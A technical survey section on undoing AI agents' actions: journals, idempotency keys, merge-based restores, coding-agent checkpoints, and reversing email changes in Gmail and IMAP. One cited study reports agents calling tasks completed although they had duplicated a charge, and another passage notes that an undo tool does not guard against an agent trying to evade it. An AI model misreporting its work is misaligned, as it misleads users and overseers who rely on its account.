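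When several agents work on the same systems, one agent's journal is not enough. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that rolling back one agent's actions may require coordinating with the others.

### The later-change guard

Even when undos run in the right order, they can overwrite changes that someone else made after the agent acted. A later-change guard compares the object's current state with the state the agent left it in, and allows the undo only if they match. The journal therefore has to record the object's state after each action as well as before it.

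How often the guard blocks an undo depends on what it compares. If it compares the whole settings file, Tomas's edit to his own line will block the undo of Alder's line. The undo can write 90 if the guard compares only Alder's line, because its value is still 0. This narrower check can miss an indirect conflict, for example if Tomas had used the storage freed by Alder's lost backups.

Comparing values can also miss a change. Suppose a colleague raises the retention from 0 to 30, then decides that 0 is correct and sets it back. The value matches the journal again, so the comparison doesn't detect the edits. A version number that increases with every edit would reveal them, but not every file system or database table has one.

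Checking the file's version separately before writing is not enough, because someone may edit the file between the check and the write. The service has to do both in one step, for instance by accepting the instruction "write 90 only if the file is still at version 7". The undo creates version 8, so the software must record that number before it undoes an earlier edit to the same file. Otherwise the next check will fail as if someone else had changed the file.

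A guard can also catch undos run in the wrong order. In the example with two edits, undoing the first edit before the second would fail the check, because the value would be 0 instead of 30.

### Undos that fail or run twice

An undo program can crash too, and when it restarts it may repeat a step it has already done. This is harmless if the step sets a value to 90, but not if it refunds a customer. RAC marks a record as compensated only after the compensating call has run, so a crash between the call and the update could lead to a second refund.

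ARIES solves this by logging each undo step, with a record of what the step changed and which action to undo next. It never undoes an undo step. After another crash, ARIES repeats the logged undo steps whose changes are missing from the disk and continues from there.

An agent's software can do something similar by writing an "undoing" record before each inverse and an "undone" record after it. If it finds only the "undoing" record, it must check whether the inverse took effect. The inverse is therefore safest when it sets a value, as in "set the stock to 40", rather than adjusting one, as in "add 5 to the stock". However, setting a value can erase later sales, so it needs the later-change guard. Alternatively, the inverse can adjust the value and carry an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the server recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.

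An undo may also fail permanently, for example when the agent lacks the authority to restore Marta's role. Rolling back the Alder project in reverse order starts with the deleted volume and then reaches Marta's access. Under RAC's rule, the rollback stops there, so it doesn't restore the mail thread, the settings or the folder, even though none of them depends on Marta's role. AtomicFaaS retries a failed inverse and then reports it for someone to resolve by hand.

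If the software fails to undo one action, it can safely continue only with unrelated actions. Suppose an agent creates a folder and moves a file into it. If the software cannot move the file out again, it must not delete the folder, since the file is still inside. After undoing what it can, it should report which actions it undid, which it failed to undo and which it skipped. An inverse with several steps, such as the reversal of an SAP payment, needs a record for each step so that the person who takes over knows where it stopped.

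There seems to be little evidence on how often undos fail halfway. *UndoBench* lists faults during compensation as a failure type but did not test them.

### When the reply never arrives

When a call times out, the request may never have reached the service, it may still be on its way, or the service may have carried it out but the reply was lost. The journal entry is "pending" in all three cases.

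A rollback has to deal with this uncertainty too. Restoring a saved value is usually safe whether or not the original call took effect. But if the agent tried to reduce a stock count by 1 and the call never arrived, adding 1 back makes the count wrong. A delayed call that sets Alder's retention to 0 could also arrive after the undo has restored it to 90.

*UndoBench* measured what happens after a lost reply, using 12 workflows such as renewing a subscription, changing a database and paging an engineer. Each trial paired a control run, in which nothing went wrong, with a run from the same starting conditions in which the service made the change but the agent received an error. Two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, ran each workflow in two agent frameworks, with three recovery methods and 20 random seeds, for a total of 2,880 paired trials.

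The agents completed 83.5 per cent of the control runs. The overall recovery rate of 46.7 per cent breaks down by method as follows.

| Method | Recovered, given a successful control run | Duplicate effects, all trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retry up to three times | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Retry with an idempotency key | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Journal without inverses | 43.9% | 51.7% |

Keys helped with only three of the 12 services, because a key works only if the server stores it and refuses to repeat the request. With keys, none of those three produced a duplicate. Recovery rose from 40 to 100 per cent on subscription renewals and from 65 to 100 per cent on wire transfers. Three other services were safe without keys. Git, for instance, rejects a second tag with the same name. The remaining six ignored the keys. Five of them duplicated the change in all 400 trials with keys, and the sixth did so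 in 36 of 80.

The overall advantage of keys is uncertain because there were only 12 workflows, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain in recovery runs from 0 to 24 percentage points. A follow-up with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, is more informative because it added support for keys to all 12 services. Recovery rose from 33.2 to 97.2 per cent, and there were no duplicates in 960 trials.

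The journal did little better than plain retrying because *UndoBench* gave it no registered inverses and no way to query the service. It was a restricted version of EvoUndo, the system in which a model writes the undo and a program checks it. It could record that it had sent a payment, but it could neither find out whether the payment had gone through nor reverse it, so it retried. The result shows that a journal is not enough by itself, but it is not evidence about journals that come with inverses.

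A fourth method, added after the main study, queried the service before retrying and did not repeat the call if it could not find out what had happened. It recovered in every trial with a successful control run. The test favored this method because the change had always taken effect, so not repeating the call was always right. If the request had never arrived, not repeating it would have left the task unfinished.

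### Stronger models and late requests

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on six simulated services. The agents had instructions to do everything exactly once. When a reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated an action in only 0.5 per cent of cases, because they usually checked before retrying. The high rates in *UndoBench* therefore reflect its small models and simple recovery methods, and don't apply to a strong model that can check the service and decide whether to retry.

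Checking fails when the request is still on its way. The agent finds nothing and sends the request again, and both requests arrive. The same six models duplicated the action in 56 per cent of these cases. When the network delivered one request twice, the figure was 74 per cent, since the agent saw an ordinary success message and had no reason to check.

Li proves that no amount of checking can solve the problem of late requests. The proof compares two cases, one in which the request is lost for good and one in which it arrives late. Until the late request arrives, every check gives the same answer in both cases. An agent that always finishes the job in the first case must resend the request at some point. If the late request has still not arrived by then, the agent will also resend it in the second case, and the action will happen twice.

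Waiting helps only if the maximum delay is short and known. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, a rule that made agents wait 120 seconds before checking led to exactly one execution in 99 per cent of cases. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour led to exactly one execution in only 84 per cent of cases.

When Li gave every service support for keys and changed nothing else, the share of cases with duplicates fell from 28 to 4 per cent. The agents attached keys in 98 per cent of cases without being forced to, but a key works only if it stays the same on every attempt. Agents repeated 432 late requests with the original key, and none led to a duplicate. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates.

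The software that keeps the journal could prevent this by deriving the key from the journal record's number. *UndoBench* derived its keys from the task, the tool and the arguments, which assumes that two identical calls in one task are always the same action. If a task included two genuine payments of the same amount to the same person, the second would be suppressed.

The agents in Li's experiment reported the task as completed in 90 per cent of the cases with a duplicate, so users can't rely on an agent's report to learn that a second charge needs a refund. The journal should have a separate entry for each attempt, or a rollback may reverse one charge and leave the other.

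### Faults in the middle of a change

A change made in several steps can stop partway. *UndoBench* tested whether the two commercial models could recover from such a fault in the four workflows where one was possible. Among trials whose control run succeeded, the table shows the percentage in which the agents recovered, grouped by when the fault occurred.

| Method | Before the change | During the change | After it, reply lost |
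| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retry | 77.2 | 0 | 43.1 |
| Retry with a key | 77.4 | 0 | 46.0 |
| Journal without inverses | 76.7 | 0 | 45.6 |
| Query, then retry | 76.9 | 25.9 | 75.0 |

If a failure occurs before the change, retrying works as well as any other method because there is nothing to duplicate. Three of the methods never recovered from a failure during the change. A key identifies one request, but recognising that request does not repair a half-finished result.

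All the recoveries in the 25.9 per cent came from one workflow, where the agent deploys a new version of a cloud service and then directs traffic to it. The query showed that the new version was already running, so the agent only had to switch the traffic. In the Git workflow, a leftover lock file blocked every further attempt. In the storage workflow, the query could not detect the partly uploaded file, so the agent uploaded it again.

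In these cases, an undo might have helped more than a retry by removing the lock file or partial upload before the agent started again. *UndoBench* did not test this because it left out sagas, the method that relies on registered inverses.

### When the agent's memory and the world disagree

An agent also keeps its own history of calls, replies and reasoning. Rolling back this history does not undo the agent's actions on other systems. *ChronoMem* (2026), for example, lets a user ask an agent to return to an earlier version of its memory, after which the agent behaves as if later conversations had not happened. If the agent sent an email during those conversations, the recipient still has it. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents, keeps a careful write-ahead log but recovers only the conversation from it after a crash.

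An agent that has forgotten an action may repeat it. *AgentRewind* (2026) prevents this for actions before the rewind point by returning the recorded replies to the agent instead of running the calls again, and it restores the files from a saved version. The agent may still repeat outside calls made after that point, because it no longer remembers them even though their effects remain. Duplicate detection may also miss these repeats. *ACRFence* (2026) reports experiments in which it failed because restored agents made tool calls that differed from their earlier ones. The paper proposes using a small language model to compare the meaning of each new call with that of the recorded ones.

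The opposite mismatch arises when something repairs the world, or only the history, without telling the agent. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds of mismatch in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They froze agents in the middle of a task, changed the history or the world, and let GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue.

In the first experiment, agents filling in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, had entered a wrong value. In 319 such situations, the researchers left the wrong value in place and changed only the history. They then measured how many of the next few entries, usually including the wrong one, were correct at the end.

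| History given to the agent | Correct entries |
| --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 50.1% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 43.7% |
| Unchanged, plus a note without content | 50.6% |
| Unchanged, plus a note giving the error and the right value | 65.8% |

Cleaning the history made the agents perform 6.4 percentage points worse than leaving the error visible (95 per cent confidence interval 4.0 to 8.9). The rewritten history and the helpful note contained the same correct value, but the rewritten history also implied that the work was done. In addition, the note came from the user, whereas the rewritten call appeared to be the agent's own. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences.

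In the second experiment, agents changed a database in a set of simulated personal apps. Pakhomov and colleagues then either kept or removed the change, and separately told the agent that it had succeeded or failed. They ran 1,040 continuations across 65 tasks. The table gives the percentage of continuations in which the agent completed the whole task.

| State of the database | Agent told of success | Agent told of failure |
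| --- | --- | --- |
| Change absent | 28.5 | 45.4 |
| Change present | 48.8 | 38.5 |

The agents did better in both rows when the message was true. If an agent is told that its action succeeded but the change is absent, it is in much the same position as an agent whose action somebody has undone without telling it. An agent that is told its action failed when the change is present resembles one that has forgotten an action that worked. In the 40 tasks where the change added a row to a table, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51 per cent of runs when it was falsely told that the action had failed, compared with 4 per cent when it was correctly told that it had succeeded.

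The failure message also stated that no data had changed, which may have encouraged the agents to repeat the action. Six of the eight models tested showed a clear effect in the same direction. The researchers did not test a working rollback system, but the results suggest that one should add a truthful account of the undo to the agent's history and leave the original action visible. RAC does the first by putting its rollback report into the model's context.

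Ding and colleagues recommend linking each outside effect to the memory records that led the agent to cause it. If one of those records later proves wrong, the links show which effects also need to be undone.

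## Files and code repositories

Declared inverses work better for files than for most other things an agent changes, because software can usually read the old content before the call, write it back without another company's help, and compare the result with a saved copy. The difficulties come from what a file's text does not show, such as its permissions, its links to other files, and any work other people have done on it since the agent's change.

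### Entries for file actions

A symbolic link is a small file that redirects programs to another path. A hard link is a second name for the same stored data, so an edit made under one name also appears under the other. Metadata means a file's permissions, owner and dates.

| Action | Inverse | What to capture | Exception that breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Create a file | Delete it | The fact that the path was free | Somebody has since added work to the new file |
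| Edit part of a file | Replace the new text with the old | The old text and the file before and after the edit | Somebody has since changed the same lines |
| Move a file or folder | Move it back | Its identification number and final path | The move replaced something at the destination, or the old path is now occupied |
| Rename | Rename it back | The old name | Other files now refer to the new name |
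| Overwrite | Write the old content back | The whole old content and the metadata | The path was a symbolic link to a file outside the captured area |
| Delete | Put the saved copy back | The content, the metadata and any other hard links | The restored copy no longer shares its data with those links |
| Change permissions | Set the old permissions | The old permissions of every affected file | The record holds only the folder's permissions, and the files inside had different ones |

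Most operating systems treat moving a file within one disk as the same operation as renaming it. To move a file to another disk, they copy it and then delete the original. This can lose metadata, which moving the file back does not recover.

Restoring a deleted file from a saved copy does not restore a hard link, and this is easy to miss. Suppose `report.txt` and `latest.txt` are two names for the same data, and the agent deletes `report.txt`. If the undo writes a saved copy to that path, the two files will have identical text, so comparing their contents would not reveal the problem. But the next edit to one will no longer appear in the other. The exact inverse is to create a new hard link to `latest.txt`, which the software can do only if it recorded the link.

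If `notes.txt` is a symbolic link to a file outside the project folder, overwriting `notes.txt` changes that other file. A rollback system that copied only the project folder beforehand will have saved the link but not the overwritten text.

Changing the permissions of many files with one command erases their earlier settings. For example, an agent can make a whole folder readable by everyone with a single `chmod` command, even if some of the files were private. Restoring the original permissions requires a saved value for each file.

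### Moving the Alder folder back

The catalogue entry for `move` produces the call `move("archive/alder", "projects/alder")`. Suppose a colleague created a new `projects/alder` for the second phase during the hour before the manager noticed the error. The old path is now occupied, so the entry's precondition fails and the software must not run the call.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to undo moving a project folder to an archive. If nobody has taken the old path, the agent can apply the plain inverse and move the folder back, along with any edits colleagues made in the archive. If another folder now has that path, the agent could move the archived folder to a free path such as `projects/alder-phase-1` and tell the manager. This is compensation, because the files are available again but not where programs expect them. The agent could also combine the two folders, moving back every file whose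 name is free and leaving the rest for a person to sort out.

Undoing a mistake can also break something that was since changed to fit it. If somebody has pointed a backup script at `archive/alder`, the script will fail once the folder is no longer there. Searching other files for the new path before the undo would find many such references, but not those in people's bookmarks or on other machines.

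Restoring a snapshot of `projects` taken before the agent acted would instead bring back Alder's files without the later edits. If the restore resets the whole directory, it would also delete the second-phase folder. If the snapshot did not cover `archive`, a second copy of the project would remain there.

A snapshot is more useful than an inverse operation for undoing a script whose effects nobody can predict, because the snapshot only needs to have covered the right files. For overwriting and deletion, the two methods are largely the same, because the inverse operation writes back a saved copy. The remaining choices are how much the copy covers and whether the undo checks for later changes.

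Storage is less of an obstacle to snapshots than it used to be, because some file systems support copy-on-write, in which a copy shares the original's disk blocks until one of the two changes. The developer of doover, an open-source undo program for agents, measured snapshot times of about 0.19 milliseconds per file on an Apple computer, and about 70 milliseconds for a single 100-megabyte file.

### Merging the settings file

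A snapshot of `settings.yaml` can still be useful after Tomas has edited the file, if the software merges the snapshot with the current file instead of restoring it whole. A three-way merge normally combines two people's edits to a common earlier version, called the base. For an undo, the base is the file as the agent left it, and the software treats the snapshot and the current file as two edited versions of that base.

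Suppose Tomas's project is called Birch, and he raised its retention from 30 days to 60.

| Setting | Base: after the agent's edit | Saved: before the agent's edit | Current | Merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alder's retention | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Birch's retention | 30 | 30 | 60 | 60 |

Write b for a line in the base, x for the same line in the saved file and y for the line in the current file. The merge follows this rule:

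- If y = b, take x.
- If x = b, take y.
- If x = y, take either.
- Otherwise, report a conflict.

For Alder's line, the current value equals the base, so the merge takes the saved value, 90. For Birch's line, the saved value equals the base, so the merge takes the current value, 60. The result is the file that would exist if Tomas had made his edit and the agent had done nothing. If Tomas had changed Alder's retention to 14, all three values would differ, and a person would have to choose.

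Real files also gain and lose lines, so the software first has to work out which lines correspond. Git usually reports a conflict if two edits touch neighbouring lines, so it might fail to merge Alder's and Birch's settings if one were directly below the other. A program that reads the file as a list of named settings would not have this problem.

A merge without conflicts can still be wrong, because merging compares text, not meaning. Suppose an agent adds a function to a program and a colleague then writes code elsewhere that uses it. Undoing the agent's edit removes the function without a merge conflict, and the program stops working. Running the project's tests after the undo would probably catch this.

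### Three ways of restoring a file

Waghmare and Sufi compared three methods: whole-file restoration, a later-change guard on the whole file, and a three-way merge. They tested each method in four scenarios on four small text files with different character sets and line endings, which gave 48 observations. The table leaves out the 12 in which the system could not save a copy and withheld the edit. Within each cell, all four files had the same outcome.

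| Later change | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| To another paragraph | Later work erased | Undo deferred, later work kept | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| To the same line | Later work erased | Undo deferred, later work kept | Undo deferred, later work kept |

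Restoring the whole file erased somebody's work in all eight cases with a later edit. The guard erased nothing, but it left the agent's mistake in place in all eight. The merge left the mistake in place only in the four cases where the edits overlapped.

The four files are variations on one test, so the experiment shows what each method does, but it can't be used to estimate how often each would succeed. Each later edit was complete before the undo began, so Waghmare and Sufi did not test what happens if a colleague saves the file during the undo. They also compared only text, not metadata.

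### Undoing a Git commit

In Git, a commit is a saved version of the project, and a branch is a label on the latest commit in a line of work. A soft reset moves that label back without changing the staging area or the working files. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, it undid an ordinary commit exactly, even when the programmer had staged one version of a file and then kept editing.

During a pending merge, the soft reset loses markers such as `MERGE_HEAD`, which identifies the commit being merged in. Without it, Git does not record in the next commit that the two lines of work have joined, so a later merge may raise the same conflicts again. A catalogue entry could perhaps save the marker files before the commit and restore them afterwards, but Waghmare and Sufi tested only the documented method.

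The reset also went wrong when a colleague had committed after the agent. The command reset the branch to `HEAD~1`, the commit before the latest one, which was now the agent's own. This removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on the disk. A guard that first checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest deferred the undo and kept both commits.

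The underlying error is naming the target by its position. An entry should store the commit's Git identifier, which should be checked before a reset. If other commits have followed, Git's `revert` command, which was not among the tools tested, can create a new commit that reverses the identified one, using a three-way merge to keep later work. This restores the files but leaves the original commit in the history, so a password that the agent had committed by mistake would still be there.

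Removing something from the history is riskier. *AgentRewind* describes a test task in which colleagues' unmerged work survives only in commits that no branch points to, while old commits contain leaked passwords. To remove the passwords, the agent has to rewrite the history and discard old commits. If it does this before putting the unmerged work back on a branch, it destroys that work permanently.

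### What coding agents save

Several coding agents can now undo changes by restoring snapshots, usually called checkpoints. Some save only files that the agent changes through its own editing tools. According to Anthropic, Claude Code creates a checkpoint at each user prompt but does not track files that the agent modifies through shell commands, so it cannot restore a file that the agent deletes with `rm`. Microsoft warns in *Review and revert agent changes* that restoring a checkpoint in its VS Code editor does not reverse completed terminal commands.

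Other products save a snapshot of the project directory, regardless of which tool changes it. GitHub says that rewinding its Copilot command-line agent reverts changes made by shell commands, but also reverts the user's own edits since the snapshot. The rewind also deletes every file created in the workspace since then, and it cannot be undone. Google's *Checkpointing* describes a similar snapshot for Gemini CLI, kept in a separate "shadow" Git repository to avoid interfering with the project's own.

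OpenCode's *Undo* describes how OpenCode, an open-source agent, captures the directory before and after each step by the model and records which files changed. An undo restores only those files, which can include files changed by a shell command.

| Product | Project files changed by shell commands | User's later edits | Other limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Not restored | Normally kept, except in files the agent also edited | Leaves out most edits by subagents (helper agents) and all linked files |
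| VS Code | Not restored | Overwritten in the affected files | Does not reverse network requests or deployments |
| Copilot CLI | Restored | Reverted | Works only in a Git repository with at least one commit |
| Gemini CLI | Restored if a checkpoint came first | Reverted | Off by default; saves when the user approves a tool that modifies files |
| OpenCode | Restored in the active directory | Overwritten in the affected files | Leaves out ignored files, untracked files over 2 MiB, and changes from interrupted steps |

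Tools that can undo the effects of shell commands therefore often erase the user's own edits too, for the same reason that whole-file restoration erased later work in the experiment. In VS Code, the user can undo a single edit made with Copilot's own tools and keep the others.

Programmers tell Git to ignore files such as local databases and files containing passwords, so neither the project's repository nor a snapshot that follows the same rules has a copy of them. Docker's *Snapshots* describes the same omission in Docker Agent, which also skips new files over 2 MiB. Git records whether a file is executable but not its owner or other permissions, so a snapshot that relies on Git alone cannot undo most permission changes.

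Some of these products could not undo moving the Alder folder. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, the guide for developers who build their own agents on Claude, states that a rewind does not undo creating, moving or deleting directories. A rewind also does not cover files on a network drive, where a firm might well keep its projects.

Products also differ in how they treat files created after the checkpoint. Kiro's command-line agent keeps them by default and deletes them only if the user asks for a "hard" restore. This default is safer because a leftover file is easier to deal with than a missing one. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes checkpoints that include connected databases as well as files. The user chooses whether to restore the database along with the code, and can roll forward again after going back too far.

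Checkpoints also expire. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session's last snapshot. Anthropic and the code-editor company Cursor advise users to keep using Git for permanent history, and OpenCode warns that its snapshots do not replace Git commits or backups.

### Declared rules for shell commands

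The program doover tries to supply the undo that Claude Code lacks for shell commands. Its 66 rules state which files a command such as `rm`, `mv` or `git checkout` puts at risk. Before Claude Code runs a command, doover analyses it, looks up the rule, copies those files and records the action in a journal. It can copy files from anywhere on the disk, including outside the project. For the Alder folder, it would recognise `mv` and save the affected paths.

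For a command it cannot analyse, such as the script `deploy.sh`, doover copies the agent's working directory and lets the command run. This differs from the two defaults described earlier for unlisted actions, which are to ask a person or to assume that the action has no side effects. Copying the directory avoids interruptions, but doover cannot restore files that the script deletes from other directories. For commands that act on remote systems, such as one that deletes a database table, doover only records in its journal that it cannot recover the data.

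Doover's undo does not run if someone has changed a file since the action, unless the user forces it. By default, it also does not run if the snapshot is incomplete, which can happen because doover stops copying after five seconds. Users can add rules for other commands but cannot weaken the supplied rules, so they cannot accidentally declare `rm` safe.

These details come from the developer's description of version 0.1.0. They show that a catalogue can cover part of what an agent does in a shell, but they are not independent evidence of how well it works. The developer warns that doover protects against mistakes, not against an agent that tries to evade it.

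### Rewinding the agent together with its files

AgentRewind, a research system from August 2026, restores an agent's files and its context together. The context is the history of instructions, tool calls and replies from which the model works. Each time the model is about to make a decision, the system saves a checkpoint

d = (c, s)

where c is the context and s is the state of the workspace directory. If the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint from a list that summarises each step. It also writes a "rewind memory", a note on what it tried and why that failed. The system then puts back the files and the context, adds the note and lets the agent continue.

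The model decides when to go back and how far, but does not work out how to restore anything. The restoration covers only the workspace, so it does not undo network requests or changes to outside services.

The researchers tested AgentRewind on 82 long programming assignments, each with a hidden list of 5 to 12 requirements. Whenever an agent submitted its work, a program reported the first requirement the work failed. A run ended if the agent failed the same requirement five times in a row. The table compares agents that could rewind with agents that could only carry on from where they were. All the agents used GPT-5.4, and the three programs named in the table are different software for running them.

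| Test | Carrying on | AgentRewind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 82 assignments, mini-SWE-agent | 62.2% | 87.8% |
| 82 assignments, FnCallAgent | 58.5% | 81.7% |
| 82 assignments, CodeAgent | 67.1% | 82.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark | 78.7% | 83.1% |

The gain on the existing benchmark is much smaller. The researchers built the 82 assignments from older tasks, and many involve operations that the tools cannot reverse, such as dropping a database column. Every assignment can be solved without going back, but a mistake is likely to have worse consequences than in ordinary work. The agents also had a reliable signal that something was wrong, which the manager's agent in the Alder example lacked.

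One assignment shows how saved files help. The agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and list a set of image files, including six deliberately broken ones that had to stay unchanged. Using the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it ran the listing program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the broken files with valid images. An agent that could only continue from that point later made new broken files, which the library correctly rejected, but their contents did not match the originals. An agent that restarted from the beginning got the originals back each time but lost its repairs, and it failed in all 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point just before the listing, kept the repairs and met all ten requirements.

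Another experiment comes close to comparing a model's own repairs with a return to saved state. The researchers continued each of 50 failed runs twice from the same point, asking the agent each time to try something different. Agents that could only carry on completed 8 per cent of the tasks, while agents with AgentRewind completed 30 per cent. The experiment measured task completion, not whether changes were undone exactly, and the agents with AgentRewind had saved files that the others lacked.

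The researchers also removed parts of the system in turn.

| Version | Assignments completed |
| --- | --- |
| Complete system | 87.8% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |

An agent that never rewound completed 62.2 per cent. An agent whose context was rewound but whose files were not did worse, having lost the record of changes that were still on the disk. Pakhomov and colleagues found similar harm when they made an agent's history inconsistent with the state of its environment. Restoring both context and files without the note also did worse than not rewinding, probably because the agent repeated its mistake.

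The note can mislead the agent. If it mentions that the agent has written the change log, but the rewind has removed that file, the agent may not write it again. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* criticises AgentRewind for not checking whether such information is still valid, and for relying mainly on the agent to notice that it is stuck. Its own system adds language-model reviews at varying intervals and keeps achievements from abandoned attempts as history, not as current facts. The system raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over other methods.

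Like the other whole-directory snapshots, AgentRewind's restoration reverts every later change in the workspace and removes every new file, so in a folder shared with Tomas it would erase any work he had done since the snapshot. It is better suited to a directory that belongs to the agent alone, from which a person copies the finished result.

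## Email

An agent with access to a mailbox can label, move or delete its user's messages, and most of these changes have an inverse. It can also send mail, directly or through a forwarding rule, and the user usually cannot remove a message from someone else's mailbox. In the Alder example, archiving the "Alder weekly" thread changed only the manager's mailbox, while the notice that the project had ended went to the client and the project team.

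Some actions that look private also send information to others. When a user opens a message, her mail program may send the author a read receipt, and marking the message as unread does not take the receipt back.

### Entries for mail actions

| Action | Inverse | What to capture | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add a label | Remove the label | Which messages already had it | Removing it from the whole thread also takes it off those messages |
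| Mark as read | Mark as unread | Which messages were unread | A read receipt may have gone out |
| Archive | Return to the inbox | Which messages were in the inbox | Replies may have arrived since |
| Move to a folder | Move back | The old folder and the message's new identifier | The old folder may no longer exist |
| Move to trash | Take out of the trash | The old folder or labels | The mail service empties the trash after a set time |
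| Delete permanently | None; adding a saved copy is compensation | The whole message, its flags and its date | Works only if software made the copy beforehand |
| Save a draft | Delete it, or restore the draft it replaced | The earlier draft, if there was one | The user may have edited or sent it since |
| Create a filter or forwarding rule | Delete the rule | The rule's identifier and the time of its creation | Forwarded mail stays with whoever received it |
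| Send | None after delivery; a correction is compensation | The message's identifier and all its recipients | The recipients may have read it |

Some tools for agents already include such pairs. OpenWork Labs' *Archive, unarchive, mark read or unread, star or change Gmail message labels* documents a tool with three, each of which changes one message. As with the grant of Marta's role, these pairs still need captured state, because "unstar" could otherwise remove a star that the user had added before the agent acted.

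A message moved to the trash can be restored, while a permanently deleted one may be lost, although the two actions look alike to a user. Google warns that Gmail's delete call takes effect immediately and "cannot be undone", and advises developers to move messages to the trash instead, where they normally stay for 30 days. Microsoft's Exchange Online normally keeps a message recoverable for 14 days after a user removes it from the Deleted Items folder, and an administrator can extend this to 30 days. A catalogue entry should therefore give the time limit for the particular service and firm.

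To make a permanent deletion reversible, the software has to copy the message before deleting it, as Patil and colleagues suggest. Restoring the copy creates a new message with a new identifier, and the software has to supply the original date and flags.

Many mail programs read and change mailboxes through the Internet Message Access Protocol (IMAP), whose current version is IETF's *RFC 9051*. A program can delete a message in IMAP by setting a flag called `\Deleted`, which it can still clear, and then sending the command `EXPUNGE`, which permanently removes every message in the folder that has the flag. An agent that wants to delete one message may therefore destroy others that the user had flagged but not yet removed. A variant, `UID EXPUNGE`, removes only the messages that the program lists. The `CLOSE` command also permanently removes flagged messages when it closes a folder, whereas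 `UNSELECT` closes the folder without removing anything.

A program can restore a message's flags in IMAP by replacing the whole list or by adding and removing individual flags. Suppose the agent marks a message as read, and the user then flags it as urgent. Writing back the old list would make the message unread but would also erase the urgent flag. Removing only the "read" flag, `\Seen`, would keep the user's change.

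An agent can also change the read state unintentionally. Fetching a message's text through IMAP sets `\Seen` unless the program uses the `PEEK` form of the request. A tool that fetches text without `PEEK` therefore needs a catalogue entry too, unless a developer changes it to use that form.

### When a moved message gets a new identifier

IMAP gives each message in a folder a numeric unique identifier (UID). Moving a message creates a copy with a new UID in the destination folder and removes the original. For example, a message with UID 42 in the inbox might get UID 1202 in the folder "Projects". The server normally reports both UIDs in its reply, and undoing the move requires the new one.

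An undo that looks for message 42 in "Projects" can fail without reporting an error. The IETF specifies that a server ignores a nonexistent UID, so the move command can return "OK" when nothing has moved. If "Projects" contains another message 42, the undo moves the wrong one. The entry's success test therefore has to check that the message is back in the old folder.

Moving the message back gives it a third number, say 57. This matters if the journal holds an earlier action on the same message. Suppose the agent marked message 42 as read and then moved it. The rollback reverses the move first and then has to mark message 57 as unread, but the journal entry for that action still refers to message 42. The software therefore has to track changes to the message's number as it works backwards.

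Programs can also refer to a message by its position in the folder, but that position changes whenever an earlier message is removed. Storing it would repeat the mistake of undoing a Git commit by its place in the branch. UIDs are much safer, though a server may occasionally have to renumber a folder. When it does, it also changes the folder's `UIDVALIDITY` number. The journal should store both the UID and `UIDVALIDITY`, and the undo should stop if `UIDVALIDITY` has changed.

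A server may withhold the new UID if the program has permission to put messages into a folder but not to open it. The agent can then move a message there and be unable to get it back. A precondition can detect this before the move.

Outlook's programming interface also changes a message's identifier by default when the message moves to another folder, but a program can request identifiers that stay the same within a mailbox. This is mostly not a problem in Gmail, because it files messages by label and a message keeps its identifier when its labels change.

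### Returning the archived thread to the inbox

In Gmail, a message is in the inbox if it has the label `INBOX` and unread if it has the label `UNREAD`. Archiving a message removes `INBOX`, and there is no separate "archived" state. One call can remove both labels, as the example in Nylas' *gmail api batch modify labels* does. Suppose the agent made such a call on the whole "Alder weekly" thread, which contained three messages.

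| Message | Before the call | After the call | Undo by adding both labels to the thread | Undo from captured labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 June | Archived, read | Archived, read | Inbox, unread | Archived, read |
| 8 June | Inbox, read | Archived, read | Inbox, unread | Inbox, read |
| 15 June | Inbox, unread | Archived, read | Inbox, unread | Inbox, unread |

The obvious inverse of the agent's call restores only the last message correctly. The undo needs one saved bit per message for each of the two labels, or six bits for the three-message thread. In practice, the software reads every message's labels before the call, then undoes the call by restoring to each message only the labels that the call removed from it.

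If the undo returned the message of 15 June to the manager's inbox but left it marked as read, she might never notice it, because it would look like one she had already dealt with.

The client might reply before the manager asks for the undo. According to Google's *Archive Gmail messages*, a reply to an archived message brings it back to the inbox. An undo that checks only whether the conversation is in the inbox would then do nothing, leaving the message of 15 June marked as read. Adding both labels to the whole thread would mark the client's reply as unread even if the manager had already read it. An undo that works message by message leaves the reply alone, because the journal has no record of the agent changing it.

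Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether labelling a thread affects later messages. According to its guide to labels, labels exist only on individual messages, and a message that joins a thread later does not inherit the thread's existing labels. But according to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, which describes a Gmail server for agents, labelling a thread also affects future messages in it. If the reference is right, removing an unwanted label from the recorded messages would not be enough to undo the labelling. Whoever writes the entry can check by labelling a disposable thread, replying to it and looking at the reply's labels.

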